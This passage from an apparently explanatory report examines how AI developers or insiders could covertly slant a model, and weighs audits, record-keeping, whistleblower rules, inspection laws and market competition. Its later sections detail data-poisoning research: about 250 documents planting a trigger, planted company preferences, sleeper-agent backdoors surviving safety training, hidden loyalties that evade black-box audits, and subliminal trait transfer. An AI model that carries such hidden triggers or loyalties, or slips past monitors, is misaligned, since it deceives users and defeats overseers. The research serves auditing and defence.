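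Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. The first, white-box access, covers the model's weights and internal calculations. It lets auditors compute gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would alter the output, and use them to search for triggers instead of guessing. Auditors can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which makes some backdoors easier to find. And they can fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but didn't remove.

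One of the paper's examples is whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with query access can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With the weights, the auditor could train a classifier to guess from the model's internal activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model would have no basis for pandering, which is better evidence than a collection of conversations without pandering. The paper acknowledges that these methods are imperfect, and a classifier might fail because it was a bad one.

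Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, internal test results and records of how the developer built the model. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had missed. Training records can also help auditors trace a problem to a deliberate choice, which they can't do from the model's answers alone. Training data can even reveal planted loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers who questioned such models mostly missed the loyalty, while inspection of the training data reliably found the samples that caused it.

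*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more cautious case. It treats query access as the minimum for any useful audit and argues that such access creates fewer risks than deeper access. It also says that a system's answers faithfully show how it behaves in practice. This is a real advantage over studying the weights alone. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, but a suspicion of deliberate concealment seems a good reason to grant it.

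Wider access does create security risks, because an inspector could leak the weights, which are valuable to rivals and could be dangerous if misused. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer could keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely, perhaps after developing them on a mock version, or could host auditors in a secure room on its premises. As precedents, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on similar terms, and financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and professional rules. They also suggest that an AI company's own employees may be a greater risk than outside auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

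These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. Some seemingly harmless calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about individual requests. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep their data filters secret, since an attacker who understood them could write poisoned text that gets through. Inspectors would have to learn about those filters to check them. The risks seem manageable with a few vetted inspectors on site, but much less so with many outside firms.

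### Keeping records that inspectors can use

An inspector who arrives a year after training can see only what the company kept. Several of the proposed internal controls would make it harder to alter a model secretly and would leave evidence if someone did.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to the training data, and any new model before release. The company would log who approved the release, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. It would keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with a record of where each item came from and, for synthetic text, which model wrote it. It would also store a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Under these rules, an engineer who wanted to add the 3,000 conversations would need a colleague's approval, and an inspector could later find both names.

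Even if two people must approve a change to a model's training, a chief executive could tell both to approve it. Kwon and colleagues therefore want no exemption for executives, and argue that seniority alone should not give anyone the power to make such a change. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when powerful people are not accountable. They are also concerned about junior researchers, who handle the training systems directly and attract less attention than executives. The law may not deter either group, because as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main US computer-crime statute applies to employees who corrupt a model using access they legitimately have.

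The technical controls have gaps as well. A hash can show that the model in public use is the one the company approved, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Inspectors can't check the training by repeating it either, since two runs on the same data don't produce identical models. Saving every intermediate step would allow a fuller check but would take an enormous amount of storage. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, so the log would have to include prompts too.

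These measures would slow the company down. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this discourages companies from adopting many of them, and that dividing the work among separate teams can leave only a few people who understand the whole process. They would start with voluntary federal standards and exercises in which private security firms try to poison frontier models. The exercises would at least show whether the controls work before anyone made them compulsory.

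Kwon and colleagues also want developers to test for favouritism towards named actors. An auditor could give the model the same tender documents several times, changing only the name of the bidder, and check whether the model keeps choosing one company. The same method works for politicians, governments and the developer itself. It requires many realistic situations for each actor, and it fails if the model shows favouritism only in response to a trigger the auditor doesn't know.

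Many developers use other AI models to monitor their released models for bad behaviour. A person who can corrupt the main model may be able to corrupt its monitor too, so Kwon and colleagues want the monitoring tools to come from a separate source. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that officials can check one company's model against another's. This check works only if the models are independent. Models trained on much the same web text, or on each other's output, may share a slant, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

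### Employees and outside researchers

If two people conspired to falsify the records, a colleague who noticed would be the person most likely to reveal it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the most detailed protections for such people. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. Each quarter, developers must also show the reports to officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Employees can also go to the state attorney general or federal authorities.

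These protections are narrow. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and only reports of a violation of the act or of a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A contractor who noticed that the writing guidelines favoured our politician would probably fail both tests. The contractor could still turn to Illinois's general whistleblower law, but would need to show that it covered both the job and the complaint.

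California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, similarly limits its protection to people who disclose "significant health and safety risks", in the words of the California Governor's Office (2025). Covered employees can sue an employer that retaliates and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

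Outside researchers are in a weaker position because the Illinois whistleblower section applies only to employees. A researcher who tests a chatbot for hidden slant usually depends on an account that the developer can close. A legal safe harbour would stop developers from suing or banning people who test their systems in good faith and handle the results responsibly. It would not give anyone inside access, but researchers who are free to publish awkward findings can give inspectors an idea of where to look.

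### The inspection regimes so far

Several governments and companies have committed to some form of inspection, but few of these commitments cover the content of a model's answers.

| Regime | Who inspects | What they may see | Does it bind developers? | Is undisclosed influence on content in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires and pays | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit, under security rules | Yes; annual audits start in 2028 | No, unless it is part of a catastrophic risk |
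| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register, some with further state credentials | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No developer has to have an audit | Only where another state law makes the relevant controls necessary |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Answers to its requests, and the model itself | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Partly, through the required training-data summary |
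| White House accord | An external auditor, alongside internal controls | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Outside evaluators placed in the company | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The Illinois act comes closest to the inspections that Casper and colleagues had in mind. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Their auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict their notes and copying. If a developer fails to have an audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

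The auditors, however, only check whether the developer complies with the act's rules on catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by the AI, or escape from human control. A chatbot's covert influence on an election would not meet this definition. But one of those rules requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. An audit of those protections might expose an engineer's tampering, but a change that the chief executive approved would presumably count as authorised.

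The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state may not be able to detect a lenient audit, because the developer sends officials a redacted report and no state body has an explicit right to see the full one, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. Illinois could address both problems by choosing the auditors itself and receiving their reports directly. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, and could fund the audits the same way.

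California began by regulating auditors, through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous year. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

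Neither law requires developers to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, which gives it some reason to pay for one. AB 2013, the state's training-data law, requires an accurate summary, and the definition of a covered audit might allow an auditor to compare that summary with the actual datasets. This is an inference from the definition, and nobody seems to have tested it.

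OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that made some deadlines about a year earlier and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

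In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works in the building could learn much more than one who visits once a year, especially from casual conversations with staff. But these commitments are voluntary, so each company can decide which records its evaluators see and can withdraw its commitment.

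Similar doubts apply to the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but a government can be a principal too. An overseer who answered to a politician would be poorly placed to investigate a model that favoured that politician.

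The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission chooses what to investigate and isn't paid by the companies it investigates, so it avoids the main weakness of the Illinois audits.

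The Commission has started by asking companies for information. By late November, according to Uuk, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including what they had changed in response. The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify those claims and, where necessary, to move from requesting information to conducting evaluations.

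Any of these regimes could cover undisclosed influence by having inspectors also ask whether anyone has trained or instructed the model to favour a named actor without saying so. An inspector could put that question to the staff who approve training changes and compare their answers with the logs. The question would need careful wording to confine it to whether the company concealed something from its users. If inspectors also judged whether the model's politics were fair, the state would gain influence over its answers, which is what xAI accuses California of seeking.

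## The case for competition over compelled disclosure

Some critics of disclosure and inspection think a government with the power to examine a model will be tempted to use that power to change the model's answers. They would rather let developers build models with different leanings and anyone test and compare them. Few people hold this view in full. xAI comes closest in its lawsuit against California, where it objects even to a short public summary of its data. Civil-liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) object to officials judging whether a model is neutral, but not to testing models for bias. The Knight Institute supports California's law.

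Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, make the fullest case for competition. They define communication bias as a model's systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives, whether or not its developer intended it. They think EU law addresses this bias only through rules written for other purposes. They want competition to complement those rules, including the duty to publish training-data summaries, and do not propose to abolish any of them.

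### Why nobody can define a neutral answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a politician's tax cut was a good idea, and that 70% of the public but only 10% of economists approve of it. A chatbot that gave both sides equal space would devote half its answer to the case for the cut. One that followed public opinion would devote 70% to it, and one that followed economists would devote 10%. Each rule could reasonably be called neutral, but no answer can satisfy all three, and choosing between them is a political judgement. The chatbot could decline to answer, but then its developer would have to decide which questions are too political.

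Checking facts wouldn't settle whether a model's output is slanted, because a slant can come from emphasis or from claims that are neither true nor false. Kuenzler and Schmid add that training meant to prevent harmful output can introduce further bias. A 2025 paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described true political neutrality as "theoretically and practically impossible", as quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025).

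This is a good argument against requiring models to be neutral, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to be honest. Testers don't need a definition of neutrality to ask whether a developer wrote 3,000 conversations in a politician's favour without telling anyone, or to swap two politicians' names in a prompt and compare the answers.

### What competition could do, and what mandates cost

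If no official can define a neutral answer, users may be safer with several models that lean different ways. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that low barriers to entry would dilute the influence of any one company. Users could compare about equally accurate models that answer particular questions differently, and no authority would have to decide which opinions to remove. Companies would also have a reason to keep looking for the most accurate and least partial model.

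Kuenzler and Schmid do not expect this to happen without help. Companies profit from holding people's attention, while users bear most of the harm from biased answers, so a company can succeed commercially with a slanted model. They therefore want users to have a say in how developers choose data, train models and evaluate the results. They would also explicitly bring language models under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which stops very large platforms from favouring their own products or using their business customers' private data to compete with them. A developer covered by those rules could not rank its own accounting program above Brand A without good reason.

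They also propose outside audits, access for vetted researchers, and powers for authorities to require design changes. This is a lot of regulation for a pro-competition programme, but most of it concerns how companies behave and who can examine them, not which opinions a model may express.

Critics of disclosure mandates worry first about trade secrets. If competitors acquired every important dataset they learned about, as xAI predicts, detailed disclosure could make models more alike and leave users with less choice. Because the published summaries are so vague, this objection applies mainly to the stricter rules that would make disclosure useful.

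Disclosure could also help outsiders manipulate a model. Kuenzler and Schmid expect some groups to try to influence training data, and these groups could use a detailed list of sources to decide where to put their text. But manipulators already know that developers use Common Crawl and public code sites, and Pliny the Liberator planted text in DeepSeek's training data without an official summary. Publishing the exact filtering rules would increase this risk much more than publishing broad categories of data.

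Mandates can also reduce competition directly. Kuenzler and Schmid point out that compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's resources, and that large companies are better placed to influence the rules. But their greatest concern about rules on content is that governments might press AI companies to promote or suppress particular views. Governments might cite public safety to do this, as they have to justify restricting speech and shutting down the internet.

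### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

Federal purchasing rules in the United States offer a test of that last worry. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

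This exception brings the order close to a ban on undisclosed influence. A developer can show that it has been open about its judgements by giving the government its system prompt, behaviour specification or test results, and officials are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. However, the exception covers only the developer's own judgements and does not extend to favouring a "dogma". The only dogma the order names is associated with the president's opponents.

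The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- its acceptable-use policy;
- a summary document about the model, system or data;
- guides for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

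An agency that needs more assurance can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and training that affects factual accuracy. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with foreign rules. A vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose its own fine-tuning and prompts.

If the vendor answered honestly, these requests could expose a system prompt that favoured the politician. They would be less likely to expose the 3,000 conversations, because the minimum documents usually contain only a summary of training and the longer list does not specifically include fine-tuning examples. The vendor's disclosures go to the agency, so ordinary users learn nothing from them.

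Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires two years after it was issued unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for civilian departments, then wrote a standard contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), omitted the order's exception for judgements that users can readily discover, so a developer could have broken the rule by building in a political view it had openly published. GSA also reserved the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks it did not have to disclose.

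After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a much milder clause on 28 September. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for its own contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relays a report by DefenseScoop. The table compares the successive rules.

| Rule | Standard for the model's answers | If the vendor falls short |
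|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truth-seeking and neutrality, with DEI named as a dogma | Time to correct the problem, then possible termination, with the vendor paying to remove the system |
| Budget-office guidance, December 2025 | The same principles, without naming DEI | Possible termination if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to meet both principles, with DEI named again | Suspension or termination, with no cap on reasonable removal costs |
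| GSA final clause, September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Truth-seeking and neutrality | Vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice; possible contract action |

The administration defends its policy by distinguishing buying from regulating. In the order, Trump writes that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but is obliged not to buy inaccurate ones. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and sell its model to other customers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the policy as protection from models that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The order gives examples such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical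 figures.

Some critics accept part of this defence. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, writes that agencies have a valid interest in accuracy and in avoiding bias that a vendor has deliberately built in. A benefits office that used a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, for example, would have good reason to ask about the chatbot's system prompt. Tillipman objects to making the government the judge of neutrality, especially a government that called its own order "Preventing Woke AI".

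In their comments on the March draft, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argued that neither the government nor a vendor could define or measure ideological neutrality. They also thought the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while listing a viewpoint it disfavoured. A developer might have to treat a mention of systemic racism as ideology in one answer and as historical accuracy in another. The law firm Baker Botts similarly warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideological content.

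EPIC (2026) warned in August that vague standards, combined with the government's own tests, could push developers to change their models to suit a particular administration. This would affect the public if a company sold the same model to everyone, but most of the effect might stay inside government if the company made a separate government version. The published rules do not show which companies have made separate versions.

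In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism. She supports the aim of neutral public systems but thinks the budget office has done too little to achieve it. Vendors can largely evaluate themselves, user complaints may go only to the vendor, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her organisation and others complained that xAI's Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the administration continued to expand its use. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but as of March 2026 Hickok had seen no sign of them.

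The two criticisms are compatible, because a vague rule that officials rarely enforce still lets them overlook one vendor's failings and pursue another's. This is a risk and not yet an established abuse, since the public record of these rules contains no case of an agency forcing a developer to change a model's political answers.

The administration took its toughest action against a developer in a separate dispute, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over its possible use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that GSA also ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic. CDT and its allies see this and the neutrality rules as part of one effort to use federal money for political pressure. The Claude dispute partly supports their view,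 since it shows the government using its purchasing power against a developer's policies, but it concerned how the government could use the model rather than any slant in its answers.

The final GSA clause removed much of what the critics feared. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it no longer includes the ban on partisan judgements or most of the references to the "unbiased AI principles". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the clause now applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the shorter version gave officials less opportunity for "political weaponization".

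GSA did keep its right to test for unsolicited ideological content. Corynne McSherry of EFF supports testing for bias but told FedScoop that ideological content could mean very different things to different people (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon has kept the original principles and made compliance mandatory, although its officials can adapt the wording to each purchase (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that broad wording could lead officials to apply the rules unevenly and could deter smaller contractors.

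This history supports a narrower conclusion than the case against all mandates. Almost every objection concerns the government deciding which views are acceptable. A duty to reveal system prompts would be much harder to abuse without such a judgement. But the executive order made disclosure a way to satisfy a neutrality rule, and another government could add a similar rule to a disclosure law that began without one.

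### Can open weights keep developers in check?

Some people want developers to release their models' weights, which would limit the developers' power by letting others change a model without permission. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released the Llama models, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would prevent a few companies from holding most of the power over AI. He also had a commercial interest, since Meta did not depend on selling access to its models.

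Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's system prompt, search sources or steering software. They can keep an old version if they distrust the new one, and can fine-tune their copy on their own examples. A newspaper that found an open chatbot too warm towards the politician could write balanced conversations about her and her rivals, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat the same tests. If the slant had come from the developer's fine-tuning, this might well reduce it. The newspaper would not need the developer's cooperation, and other people could check its revised model.

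The remedy works best when the newspaper knows what to correct. Training on balanced conversations may not affect a preference that appears only after a secret trigger. The weights don't include a list of the pages the developer filtered out. New training could supply some of the missing material, but the newspaper would first have to work out what was missing.

In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), published in *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness alone will not bring about real competition. They accept that openness can let people examine, reuse and extend a model, but companies use the word "open" for very different degrees of access. Even when a model is very open, a few large companies still control much of the computing power, data and software needed to build and run advanced systems. Outsiders who improve a company's open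 model may also strengthen the company, because it can use their work and their familiarity with its tools.

Open weights are still useful to the newspaper despite their reply, because it needs control over one chatbot, not a data centre the size of Meta's. But the reply does weaken Zuckerberg's larger claim, since every adapted copy inherits the original developer's choice of training data.

Federal purchasing rules draw a similar distinction. GSA's final clause excuses contractors from passing foreign-control requirements down to models whose makers publish the code and data as well as the weights, but not to those with only published weights. Vought's guidance is more lenient with free models. Agencies need not apply its disclosure requirements to a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though they should still check it against the principles. An agency could therefore know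 less about how a free model was trained than about how a paid one was.

### When users can't see the slant, or every model shares it

Customers can leave a company over biased outputs only if somebody notices the bias, and the e-book experiment suggests that individual users are poor at noticing it. Kuenzler and Schmid concede that users may not notice bias. A company that took money from Brand A to favour its products might lose no customers, and could use the money to undercut more honest competitors.

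However, not every user has to notice, because a journalist or consumer group can run thousands of comparisons and warn everyone else. Competitors also have a reason to look, unless they are doing the same thing, because exposing another company's secret favouritism would be good publicity. Testers can also compare models with each other. If four chatbots recommend Brand A about a third of the time and a fifth does so nine times in ten, the fifth deserves a closer look. This method could catch one company's deliberate favouritism if it appears in ordinary answers, but probably not if it depends on a rare trigger.

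Comparing competing models is less useful for detecting a slant that most of them share by accident. Kuenzler and Schmid report that most existing models appear to lean liberal and centre on the United States, though some lean conservative on particular issues. If all five chatbots were too favourable to the politician because they were trained on the same websites, none would stand out.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of five chatbots has a 60% chance of favouring her. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five do so is

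$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08,$$

so users have a 92% chance of finding at least one alternative. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared source of text makes all five favour her, and that otherwise each does so independently with a 20% chance. Each chatbot still has a 60% chance overall, but the probability that all five favour her rises to

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.50.$$

The number of companies is the same, but users now have only about an even chance of finding an alternative. The figures are invented, but they show why the number of competitors is a poor measure of diversity without evidence of how independent their models are.

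A new company could profit from offering a different slant if enough people recognised and disliked the common one. It could also profit from telling people what they already believe. Kuenzler and Schmid worry that models which adapt to their users will create echo chambers, and competition for attention could make this worse. A market might then contain one chatbot for a politician's supporters and another for her opponents. No single company would control political information, but many people might still get a slanted account.

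### The factual questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement between supporters of disclosure, inspection and competition depends on five factual questions:

1. **How little training data can change a model's behaviour?** If a few thousand examples are enough, a broad public summary could easily miss them, and one employee could do a lot of damage.
2. **What have developers already changed, and how did people find out?** Quick discoveries by users and competitors would favour relying on the market, while discoveries that depended on leaks or internal records would favour disclosure or inspection.
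3. **How much can outsiders detect by testing a model's answers?** Competition needs tests that can find both ordinary political slants and behaviour that someone has tried to hide.
4. **What does access to training data and weights add?** Inspection is worth its costs and security risks only if it finds things that outside tests miss.
5. **How much do slanted answers change people's opinions?** The smaller the effect, the harder it is to justify the burdens of a mandate and the risk that a government will misuse it.

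## How little training data can change a model's behaviour

The amount of training data needed to change a model's behaviour depends on the change. Someone might want the model to print nonsense whenever a prompt contains an unusual phrase, to treat a false claim as true, or to speak slightly more warmly of one politician. Researchers have the firmest results for the first of these, which would do the least to change anyone's opinions.

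### The 250-document result

Data poisoning means placing text in a training set to cause a particular behaviour. Earlier work on it assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. Under that assumption, the largest models would be the safest, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) each. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rest, all in the two smallest sizes, got half or twice that. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

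One hundred documents failed. Two hundred and fifty worked at every size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter their share of the corpus shrank as the models grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
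| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution by clean documents. The choice of behaviour probably helped too, because an odd trigger phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text and the model therefore learns no competing response to it from the clean documents. A well-known politician's name, by contrast, appears on thousands of other pages, all of which affect what the model learns about her.

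The researchers found the same pattern for two other triggered behaviours, switching from English to German and obeying harmful requests. They taught the second by fine-tuning two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In all three cases, though, a distinctive phrase triggers an unmistakable behaviour, not a shift of opinion. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

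The models were also small by current standards. Even in 2024, Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times the training text of the largest model in the experiment. The number of documents needed stayed flat up to 13 billion parameters, which is a reason to expect that a few hundred would still be enough to plant a trigger in a larger model, but that is an extrapolation.

### Preferences, and what later training removes

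In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to the Brand A case. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with a little material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to a sentence praising the favoured company and to the same sentence with the names swapped.

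The largest model preferred the favoured company 52.5% of the time without the added text, and 63.7% of the time when that text made up 0.001% of the training tokens. That share is roughly 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that produced gibberish. A hundred times as much text raised the figure only to 71.5%. So a small insertion can make a model more likely to prefer a company, but doesn't make it do so every time.

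Fine-tuning the models on ordinary conversations then removed most of the tilt. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining difference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 2.6 percentage points. If this trend continued at larger sizes, ordinary post-training would protect large models fairly well against this kind of insertion, but all the models tested were far smaller than a commercial model.

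An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), reported that a bias in product and factual comparisons did survive post-training. Its models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that models of every size in that experiment were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training than usual for their size. This may explain the disagreement.

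*Sleeper Agents* (2024) drew attention to the question of persistence. Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors could survive safety training, more often in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining. Later results have been mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

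*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested two triggers throughout a full sequence of post-training, including reinforcement learning, on models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poison. A prompt counted as a success if the model produced the planted output at least once in 32 attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 92% of prompts after each stage when the trigger was ordinary text, but on only 10% to 14% when it was a rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the output.

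Post-training seems to weaken a planted general preference more than it weakens a backdoor. One likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples affect how a model compares companies but never include the backdoor's trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to it. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor just because it removed most of a planted preference.

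### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also pass on a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
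3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Call those weights $\theta_0$, and let $L$ measure how far a model is from having the trait, so that a lower value means more of it. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait:

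$$\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

The student also starts at $\theta_0$, but takes a small step towards copying the teacher's outputs on unrelated material. Let the matrix $J$ record how much each of those outputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and a step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T.$$

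To a first approximation, the effect on the student's own trait is

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\le 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher can't push the student away from the trait, and it pushes the student towards it whenever the teacher's change affects the copied outputs at all. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar one-step derivation.

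Suppose a model has only two weights. Training the teacher to love cats moves its weights by $(2,1)$, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of the weights, so its output changes by 3. With $\eta=0.1$, training the student to copy those numbers moves its weights by $(0.3,0.3)$. This takes it part of the way in the teacher's direction, although its training data contains nothing about cats. A student that started from different weights would have a different $J$, so the last expression would no longer be a square, and the step could move the student either in the teacher's direction or against it.

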